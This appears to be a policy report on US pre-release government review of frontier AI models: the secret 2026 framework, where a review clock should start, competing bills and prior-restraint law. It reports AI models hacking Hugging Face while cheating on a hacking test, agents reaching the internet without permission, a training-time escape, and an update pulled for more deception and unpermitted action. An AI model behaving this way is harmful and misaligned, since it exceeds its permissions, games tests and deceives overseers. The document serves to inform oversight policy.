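According to the same report, people defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, partly accepted the national security defence. He thought there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to pass or fail as it suited them, but knowing how long a review lasts or where to send a complaint would not help anyone cheat.

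Secrecy may also weaken the programme. Semafor reported that companies that officials hadn't briefed might not volunteer, because they didn't know what they would be volunteering for. It was reported on 8 September that more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House had still not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News.

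### Reviews since August

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be the only model whose developer has publicly confirmed a review since the framework was finished. Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He stressed that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

| Model | Government access before launch | What happened next | Length of the restriction |
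|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Tests of its safeguards in the weeks before 9 June | Export controls three days after launch | 18 days, or 19 without public access |
| GPT-5.6 | About a month of previews | Limited launch at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | A voluntary review of unknown length | Staged rollout from 3 September | No government restriction reported |

Nobody has published the start date of the Astra review. If it began once the framework was complete on 1 August, it lasted at most 32 days before Altman spoke about it on 2 September. It may equally have taken a week, or begun earlier under OpenAI's existing testing agreement. The staged rollout doesn't settle the timing either. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model first and other paying customers later. OpenAI described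 its safeguards but did not attribute the order of access to a government request.

The administration's main later initiative, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not change the 30-day window. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order because the President himself called the accord corporate "self-policing". A new interagency Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

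On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps could make a developer's own tests more trustworthy, but none gives officials more time with a model. There seems to have been no public change to the 30-day window by then.

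### Was it a partnership?

The White House describes a partnership in which officials test and advise while companies decide. Astra fits this description best, because its developer volunteered, the government reviewed the model, and the launch went ahead without a public dispute. GPT-5.6 fits it in part, because the extra tests took less than half of the 30 days the order allows and the public got the model about when OpenAI had hoped.

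It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse the White House's request, which came when Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of a nominally voluntary scheme. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable directive. So fear of the same treatment can't explain why OpenAI began cooperating, though it may help explain why it accepted limits it hadn't expected.

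The Fable directive doesn't fit the description, because Anthropic had cooperated before the launch and the government's later order was compulsory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected that this process had none of these qualities, and that applying the directive's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

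### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks review before release is reasonable in principle but objects to review that depends on relationships instead of rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes five things that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress ought to be able to find out. They are a fair test of the view that the summer's holds had no law, criteria, time limit or appeal.

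Nobody outside the process can tell what makes a model covered, because the threshold is classified and officials imposed both holds before the framework existed. De Mooy points out that export rules have long published the key lengths at which encryption software needs a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or broad categories of capability. The comparison is a little optimistic, since a key length appears in the software's specification, while learning how well a model can hack requires testing it. Still, the government could name the categories without revealing the tests.

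The order doesn't settle how long a review can last, because it is unclear what starts the 30-day clock. GPT-5.6 spent about six weeks with the government if counted from the first previews, or 13 days if counted from the limited launch. De Mooy would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model by default, and would make officials name a legal power if they wanted more time. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can already legally release a model whenever it likes. Under export controls the default is to withhold the model, so Fable 5 would have stayed unavailable to foreigners for as long as the government took no action.

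De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations had early access by early August, with no published criteria. If a bank can search its own software for flaws with the best available model two weeks before a rival can, it is safer than the rival and perhaps more attractive to customers. There is good reason to let the defenders of power grids and hospitals go first, but outsiders can't check whether officials chose on that basis.

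De Mooy asks for written reasons and an appeal to another authority, so that a developer can challenge a decision it thinks is wrong. Anthropic got a letter without details and only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer suggests may work faster than a lawsuit. Eighteen days is quick compared with litigation, but a small developer might not be able to send experts to Washington or retrain a classifier in two weeks, as a large one can.

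The public has learned very little so far about the government's reviews. De Mooy writes that days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes keeping particular technical findings secret but publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She would also attach a consequence to missed reports, such as a duty to notify Congress or the expiry of the whole programme.

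Most of the criticism therefore stands, but the Fable directive did have a claimed legal basis in export-control law, whether or not a court would have accepted it. Only the GPT-5.6 hold had no claimed legal basis. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, went further and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That describes the events of June well. It is less clear that it describes Astra's review, because almost nothing is known about that review except that the developer was content.

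### Could officials use it for politics?

Anthropic was already in court with the administration when the directive arrived. The government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to limit how officials could use its models. Anthropic's chief executive had also just published an appeal for stronger regulation. OpenAI, which had no comparable public dispute, received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order late on a Friday. Lutnick's phrase about "alignment" with US interests was also vague enough to cover more than software flaws.

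But the difference has a simpler explanation. Fable 5 was already on sale, so asking Anthropic to delay its launch would have been pointless, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet come out. The government also issued the directive after a specific report from another company and lifted it after a specific repair. A campaign against Anthropic would not easily explain why the government restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and Anthropic itself called the directive a misunderstanding.

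The evidence of a political motive is thus fairly weak, but an official who doesn't have to give reasons can stop a model for a bad reason as easily as for a good one. If officials had given written reasons in June, Congress, which was asking for the legal basis, could have compared Fable 5 with the models they left on the market.

Favouritism could also be less deliberate. Officials shared the framework mainly with the companies they invited, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the conversations. Large developers can plan a launch around rules they have read and helped to draft. If the leaks are accurate, most smaller companies don't need the rules yet, because their models fall short of the frontier or are open. They would need them once they built something better, and would then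 be negotiating with officials who already knew their competitors well.

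## Whether the clock should start at training, internal use or release

The June 2026 order ties its 30-day window to a planned release. About six weeks after President Trump signed it, a model that OpenAI never planned to release broke into another company's systems.

### The July break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on an internal test of their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never meant to release.

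METR, a research group that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the models' behaviour by agreement with OpenAI. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company began training the research model in May or June. In late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how serious what the agent had done was. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week of the July incident. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

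A waiting period before release would never have started for the research model, and it would already have ended for GPT-5.6 Sol, which launched publicly on 9 July. OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker safeguards than the public version had, so even a thorough review of that version would not have covered this test.

### Notice before training

The 2023 executive order required developers to report planned training runs but not to wait before starting them. Belfield would add a risk assessment to such reports and perhaps, in time, preapproval. For the assessment, a developer would submit evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security arrangements and its plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on the submission.

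Belfield argues that this would add little work, because companies already assess risks before such an expensive project and each does a frontier run only once or twice a year. That estimate was reasonable when he made it in 2024, but in May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models. Such runs reward a model for completing tasks and usually follow pretraining. A rule triggered only by a new pretraining run could miss all of them, and a rule that covered each one would produce many more notices than Belfield expected.

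Such early notice is useful mainly because some dangers begin during training. Thieves can steal a half-finished model, and AI agents can escape from a badly isolated computer before anyone has decided whether to release them. Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymized usage reports from the largest data centres so that they can find developers that don't file. Governments could also deny advanced chips to companies that refuse to cooperate.

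But nobody can test a model before it is trained. Belfield concedes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Suppose OpenAI had started training its research model on 1 June under a rule that required 30 days' notice. It would have given notice by 2 May, before its staff saw the warning signs. Officials would have had little reason to object to the model itself, though they could have asked how well OpenAI isolated its test computers. Notice before training is therefore a better check on a developer's security than on its model.

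In another escape, on 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Requiring a developer to justify continuing a run partly answers the objection about early notices, because the developer can use what it has learned from the run so far.

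OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called this an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how the reviews would work. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run, but they all work for OpenAI, which is an obvious weakness. Training would stop automatically if staff failed to respond to a serious alert in time, whereas in merger review a deal can proceed if the regulator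 does not respond.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed another possible trigger. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so a rule could start the clock partway through a run.

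OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify what role governments would play.

### Notice before internal use

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, made a detailed case for regulating internal use a year before the Hugging Face incident. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. A company whose model can do AI research has a strong reason to keep it from competitors. If that model secretly pursued its own goals, it could influence the design of its successors before outsiders knew it existed.

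Stix and colleagues cite METR's earlier warning that internal use can carry significant risks. They recommend that companies write a system card describing a model's capabilities, test results and safeguards, and share it with relevant government agencies before internal use begins. This is advice to companies and includes no waiting period.

The model that employees use may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), companies often remove safeguards from internal versions and let those versions read private code or start training runs. While a model stays inside the company, officials also get none of the problem reports that users and independent researchers make after a release.

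California requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, generally every three months. New York has a similar requirement. A developer that sent a summary on 1 July and put a new model to work on 2 July might not report the model until 1 October. Kwon and Casper add that the summaries don't include the underlying test data, that neither state has an independent way to check them, and that the laws don't define what it means to use a model "extensively".

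Companies therefore have some freedom to decide how much internal use to cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and EU law, applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The practical objection to a wait before internal use is that internal versions change constantly. If a developer produced a new version every week and each one needed 30 days' notice, four newer versions would be waiting by the time employees could use the first. Drafters could avoid this by requiring notice for what a model is allowed to do, not for each version. For example, the developer would file before first letting a model change its training code, and could then use later versions in the same way without filing again. This would work only if later versions behaved much like the one covered by the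 notice.

A wait before any internal use could also delay the discovery of problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff exposed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and then restored limited access. It might therefore be better to start the clock after the first trial but before wide internal use. OpenAI began requiring an alignment evaluation at that point for its Astra model, to check whether the model behaved as its developers intended.

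A rule on internal use might not have covered the July incident. Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment, when a system does useful work for the company, from development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly separates research, which includes testing in isolated environments, from practical work by employees. Under either definition, the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in research. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment more broadly, as making a system available for access or use only within the company, which could include tests. A rule meant to cover such incidents would have to name internal testing explicitly.

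### Notice before release

Release is much easier to define and observe. A developer normally has a nearly finished version to submit, and officials can test it with the safeguards that customers will get. If the developer skips the notice, officials will soon find out, because the product will be on sale.

Belfield would add a release decision to his earlier checks on training. If independent tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. These options are most useful at release, when officials know which version they are judging and who will be able to use it.

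The disadvantage of starting the clock at release is that the model may already have been stolen or used internally for months, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. By then the company has also spent most of the money and may have announced a launch date, so any objection will meet more resistance than it would have before training. If the company keeps the model for itself, the clock never starts. The 2025 Senate bill on testing at the Energy Department has the same gap. Kwon and Casper found no way to enforce it against systems used only inside a company.

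### When an update needs a new notice

California's SB 53 and the American AI Security Act apply again when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The test under the EU's Code of Practice is instead whether a change undermines the company's reasons for considering the model safe.

The two approaches can give different answers. A brief round of training that stops a model from refusing dangerous requests uses little computing power, but it would invalidate most safety arguments. Retraining a model to run faster could take far more computing power and leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Connecting a model to new software tools doesn't modify the model, but it may let the model do much more. The European test handles all three cases better, provided the company made a serious safety argument, because hardly any change would undermine a vague one.

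An earlier section suggested requiring a new notice only when an update reached a further step in measured capability, but a rule would also have to cover significant changes in behaviour, because a model can become less safe without becoming more capable. In September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the update was more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, as quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

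A developer might also release ten small updates, none of them a substantial change from the version before, and end up with a very different model. Regulators could catch this by comparing each update with the last version they reviewed.

Repairs need different treatment. If a developer can fix a security flaw in a day but has to wait 30 days to release the fix, its customers stay exposed for a month. Drafters could let developers release such repairs immediately and notify the government afterwards, although some companies would be tempted to call a larger update a repair.

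### What each starting point covers

| Clock starts before | Risks it can catch | Risks it misses | Would it have started for the July research model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Poor protection against theft, and weak isolation during training and tests | Abilities and behaviour that nobody predicted | Yes, if the rule covered reinforcement learning |
| Internal use | Misuse by employees, and models with too much access to company systems | Theft or escape during training and, under narrow definitions, during tests | Only if testing counted as use |
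| Release | Misuse by the public, and weak safeguards in the public version | Harm before release, and models that never leave the company | No |

Requiring a 30-day wait at all three points could add 90 days to a project, so a law might reserve the earlier waits for the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes a similar approach to the company's own models. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for those with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release them. But a developer may not know which level a model will reach until training is well under way.

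Some dangers will also appear between these points, as the warning signs did in late May. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

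The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 House bill, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible grounds for such an order, including a model hiding its capabilities, evading shutdown or causing at least $100 million in damage. None of these requires a planned release, so officials could act against a model still in training, but only if they knew what the model was doing.

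## Bills of late 2026 that set a fixed clock

The American AI Security Act would make a developer wait 30 days, or at most 60, before releasing a model. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It resembles merger review more closely than that autumn's other federal proposals do and appears to be the only one with a fixed number of days.

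### What the American AI Security Act would require

Gottheimer argued for a compulsory review on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the voluntary order. In the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the order "lacks real teeth". Anthropic had cooperated with the government over Mythos, but he didn't trust every future developer to do the same. (He is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, which his bill would put in charge of the reviews.)

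According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the NSA would have full access to each covered model and would check whether it could help someone launch a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The NSA would have 30 days for the review and could extend it only once, by another 30 days.

The statute would fix the length of the wait but leave much else to regulations. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The regulations would probably define exactly which models are covered. The Senate bill of 2024 instead set a compute threshold in the statute and left the length of the wait to regulations. If the statute can fix only one of the two, the length of the wait seems the better choice, because a later administration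 couldn't quietly extend it. But an administration that disliked the law could still delay the regulations, or define covered models so narrowly that hardly any developer had to file.

If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model, as under a notice-and-wait rule. If the NSA meets the deadline, the developer must generally carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which makes the bill close to an approval rule.

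Gottheimer's own description sounds more like approval. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he said the government should test new models and tell developers "This is OK" or "Make these changes".

Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 mentions a penalty for releasing a model early, a right of appeal or a limit on what the NSA may recommend. Suppose that on day 29 the NSA recommends removing most of a model's knowledge of virology, and the developer thinks this would ruin a useful research tool. The developer could probably sue under general administrative law, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions, but the model would stay off the market during the case. If the developer retrained the model instead, officials might call the result a substantially modified version and start a second review.

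### Who else could stop a release

Most of the rival proposals have no waiting period. They differ over who may stop a release and whether a judge has to agree first.

Anthropic's draft bill gives the government the narrowest power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the draft, which turns the company's June framework into statutory language. The government could block a model only if it could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft covers only dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

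The bill would regulate Anthropic, among other companies. Anthropic lost two models because of a Commerce Department letter in June, and the draft would apparently prevent that from happening again. The department also probably couldn't have met the draft's standard in that case, since the public evidence concerned a handful of software flaws that weaker models could find too. Baker Botts observes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the scale the draft describes. The threshold could still be met, because the test is future risk, but a judge would have little past experience to go on.

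The Senate draft would give officials more freedom. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other unnamed sources. Under the draft's duty of care, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company would have to sue in federal court to challenge the decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to sue. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were still discussing how much power the government should hold.

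The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, relies mainly on disclosure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it grew out of the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under the act, any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The June draft let developers publish such a report on the day of release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

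Outside auditors, called independent verification organizations, would check the developers. These would be private companies, licensed by the government and paid by the developers. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, Sexton explains. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use.

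This emergency power is a major change from the June draft. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* described that draft as relying entirely on private audits after training, with no federal veto over releases. The new power could have applied to the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face, but only if someone had noticed the danger first.

Sexton, who works at the think tank Third Way, thinks the FRONTIER Act leaves out the most important step, a required decision before release on whether a model should reach the public. He proposes compulsory vetting by either CAISI or licensed auditors, and a model that failed could not be released. He concedes that direct control by an agency would invite interference from the White House, and that auditors paid by the developers might approve whatever they were given. He writes in his memo that any decision to block a model should be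 "time-bound", but he doesn't give a number of days or specify what happens if the reviewer is late.

| Proposal | Fixed wait | Who could stop a release | Grounds | Who would have to go to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, or 60 if extended | The NSA, through its recommendations | Dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | The developer |
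| Senate draft | None reported | The government, with details still under negotiation | A judgement that the model is unsafe | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Near-term risk above a set level of harm | The government |
| FRONTIER Act | None | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer |
| Third Way's vetting | Not specified | CAISI or a licensed auditor | The model fails its safety review | Not specified |

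Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. Anthropic's draft comes closest because it defines the grounds, the decision-maker and the harm. But it has no compulsory notice period, so Commerce might learn about a danger on the day of release and need several days to prepare a case. The American AI Security Act would give officials that time but, on the available accounts, would not require them to make a case to a judge.

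### One release under five rules

Suppose a developer files a notice on 1 March and plans to release its model on 20 March.

| Rule | If officials raise no concerns | If officials want more time | What could stop the release after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of merger review | Wait ends on 31 March | Wait ends on 24 May, if the developer answers a second request on 24 April | A court order, which the agency must seek |
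| American AI Security Act | Wait ends on 31 March | Wait ends on 30 April | NSA recommendations that the developer hasn't carried out |
| June 2026 order | Release on 20 March | Release on 20 March, unless the developer agrees to wait | Nothing in the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Release on 20 March | Release on 20 March | An emergency order, which could also come earlier |
| Anthropic's draft | Release on 20 March | Release on 20 March | A court order, which could also come earlier |

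The waiting period copied from merger review could delay the developer by 65 days, compared with 41 under an extended NSA review. The developer has some control over the longer delay, because the last 30 days begin when it answers the second request. If it answered on 5 April instead of 24 April, the wait would end on 5 May. Under the American AI Security Act, answering quickly would not shorten the extension unless the NSA chose to finish early and the rules allowed release then.

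The two rules also require different work from the agency by its deadline. An agency following the merger model would need to have a lawsuit ready by 24 May, while the NSA would only need to have sent its recommendations by 30 April. Writing recommendations is much easier than persuading a judge, so the NSA would be less likely to let a dangerous model through for lack of time, but more likely to hold up a harmless one on weak evidence.

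The developer could avoid most of the ordinary delay by filing earlier. If its model were nearly finished by 18 February and it filed that day, a 30-day wait would end on the planned release date.

### Arguments for and against the wait

A 30-day wait would delay every covered release, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the pace of new ones. A company that finishes a model every four months would still release one every four months, each up to 30 days later. It would fall behind a rival that didn't have to wait, but the gap wouldn't grow over time. Even so, losing the first month of sales is expensive for a model that leads the market for only three months.

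Supporters can point out that developers already face delays that are harder to plan for than a fixed wait. The Institute for Law & AI cites improvised government action, taken under powers not designed for frontier AI and without due process for the company, as a reason to legislate quickly. A developer might well prefer a known 30-day wait to the small chance of losing a model three days after launch, as Anthropic did.

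But that bargain works only if the new procedure replaces the old powers. News accounts of the American AI Security Act don't mention any limit on export controls. If the final text has none, a developer could wait 30 days, satisfy the NSA and still receive an export-control letter from the Commerce Department a week later. Anthropic's draft addresses this by making a court order the only way to halt a model.

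Both supporters and critics of waiting periods can cite competition with China. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable to use. They supported serious action against misuse and asked for a clear public framework. A critic could make the same argument against any waiting period, since a business that needs a model today may choose a Chinese one over an American one due next month. A supporter could reply that buyers care more about whether a model will still be available next year.

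An American waiting period cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad, where Americans can download them. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies could still use the models. If a Chinese model had the same dangerous ability as an American one under review, delaying the American model would do little to protect people. The wait is more useful while American developers are ahead, because it gives officials a month to warn the people who defend power grids and hospitals.

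The case for a waiting period is strongest for models with published weights, since the 30 days before release may be the last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading. These models also create the hardest practical problems. The NSA could tell a company with a hosted model to add a filter or watch for suspicious users. Neither would do much for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filter, and nobody monitors how they use the model. The only recommendation likely to work might be not to publish the weights, so the same review could lead to small changes for a hosted model and a ban for an open one.

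Open models also make it less clear who has to file. If a university downloads a covered model and retrains it for medical research, it may have made a substantially modified version. Requiring an NSA review before the university could share its work would be excessive, but a general exemption for modified models would also cover one retrained to assist with weapons. The regulations could exempt changes that don't increase dangerous capabilities, though the university would then need to know how to test for those capabilities.

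The last dispute is about who has the staff to do the reviews. Gottheimer says that private testing groups lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. OpenAI's plan assumes a new industry of private assessors, but Khan writes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

According to published accounts, the bill would give the reviews to the NSA, although CAISI already tests frontier models. The NSA would certainly have the clearances, and it knows a great deal about breaking into computers, but it is a less obvious source of expertise on pathogens. Some developers may also hesitate to give a spy agency early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because such agencies use unrepaired flaws themselves. Requiring the NSA to tell the software's maker about every flaw it finds during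 a review would help, though outsiders would find it hard to verify that the NSA had done so.

### Is a compulsory wait a prior restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, but accepted that the government could stop a paper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

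In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lower courts had held up the *Times* for about two weeks while they considered the case. Justice Brennan, writing only for himself, thought even those temporary orders were unconstitutional, despite the courts' need for time to examine the government's claim. A waiting period for AI is meant to give officials time to examine a model, so if releasing a model is speech, Brennan's objection applies directly to the waiting period.

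No appeals court seems to have decided whether it is. The closest cases involve encryption software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said posting it online was an export that needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled, by two votes to one, that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The program was in source code, the form of software that people write and read. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that some applications had no firm deadline, and that applicants couldn't ask a court to review a refusal. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the full court ruled.

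Two later decisions gave programmers less protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because Congress was trying to stop people from breaking the locks, not from discussing them.

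Weights differ from these programs because no person writes them or can simply read them. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute them. The best reply is that researchers learn from weights by studying how models work inside. The court in *Corley* also refused to make protection depend on how easily people could understand the code.

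The First Amendment might protect a model's answers even if it doesn't protect the model's weights. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that it covers much of what AI systems produce. They reason that developers express themselves partly by shaping what a model will say, and that users have their own rights to receive information and to use the model when they write. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that a model's answers aren't the developer's speech because the developer doesn't choose the words or even know them in advance. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, which leaves the question largely open.

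If a court treated release as speech, it would ask whether the government was regulating the speech's content or a product's function. A rule aimed at function faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American users. The justices deferred heavily to Congress on national security.

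The American AI Security Act could count as regulating both what models do and the content they produce. A model that breaks into a network performs an action, much as the DVD program did, but one that helps a user make a pathogen may do so mainly by explaining how. A law that delays a model because of what it might explain looks more like a rule about content, which would have to pass a far stricter test.

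The government has won under strict rules before when the information was dangerous enough. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar material. But that case concerned one article that officials had already read, while a waiting period would apply to every covered model before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

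The film censorship cases are the closest match to a notice-and-wait rule. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either allow the film or go to court. The censor must also prove that the law doesn't protect the film, and the court must decide promptly.

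Later cases suggest how short the period must be. In 1968 the Court rejected a Chicago procedure that could take 50 to 57 days before a case reached a judge. In 1971 it allowed customs officers to seize allegedly obscene pictures, but only after reading the law to require the government to sue within 14 days and the court to rule within another 60. By these standards, a 60-day review by the NSA would be too long and even 30 days would be doubtful. A judge might allow more time for an AI model, because a proper evaluation takes weeks, while a censor can watch a film in an afternoon.

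The bill's larger problem under *Freedman* is that the NSA wouldn't have to go to court. Its recommendations would generally block the release, and the developer would have to sue. The Senate draft, as reported, has the same problem. Anthropic's draft and a faithful copy of merger review would both do better, because the government would have to go to court.

Supporters of the bill would say that *Freedman* is the wrong precedent, because the NSA would look for dangerous abilities, not objectionable opinions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large events in public parks. Officials had 14 days to decide and could take 14 more, and they didn't have to go to court to refuse a permit, because the rule applied regardless of what anyone planned to say. But the Court still required clear standards and effective review by judges. An open-ended power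 to make recommendations would have trouble passing even this easier test.

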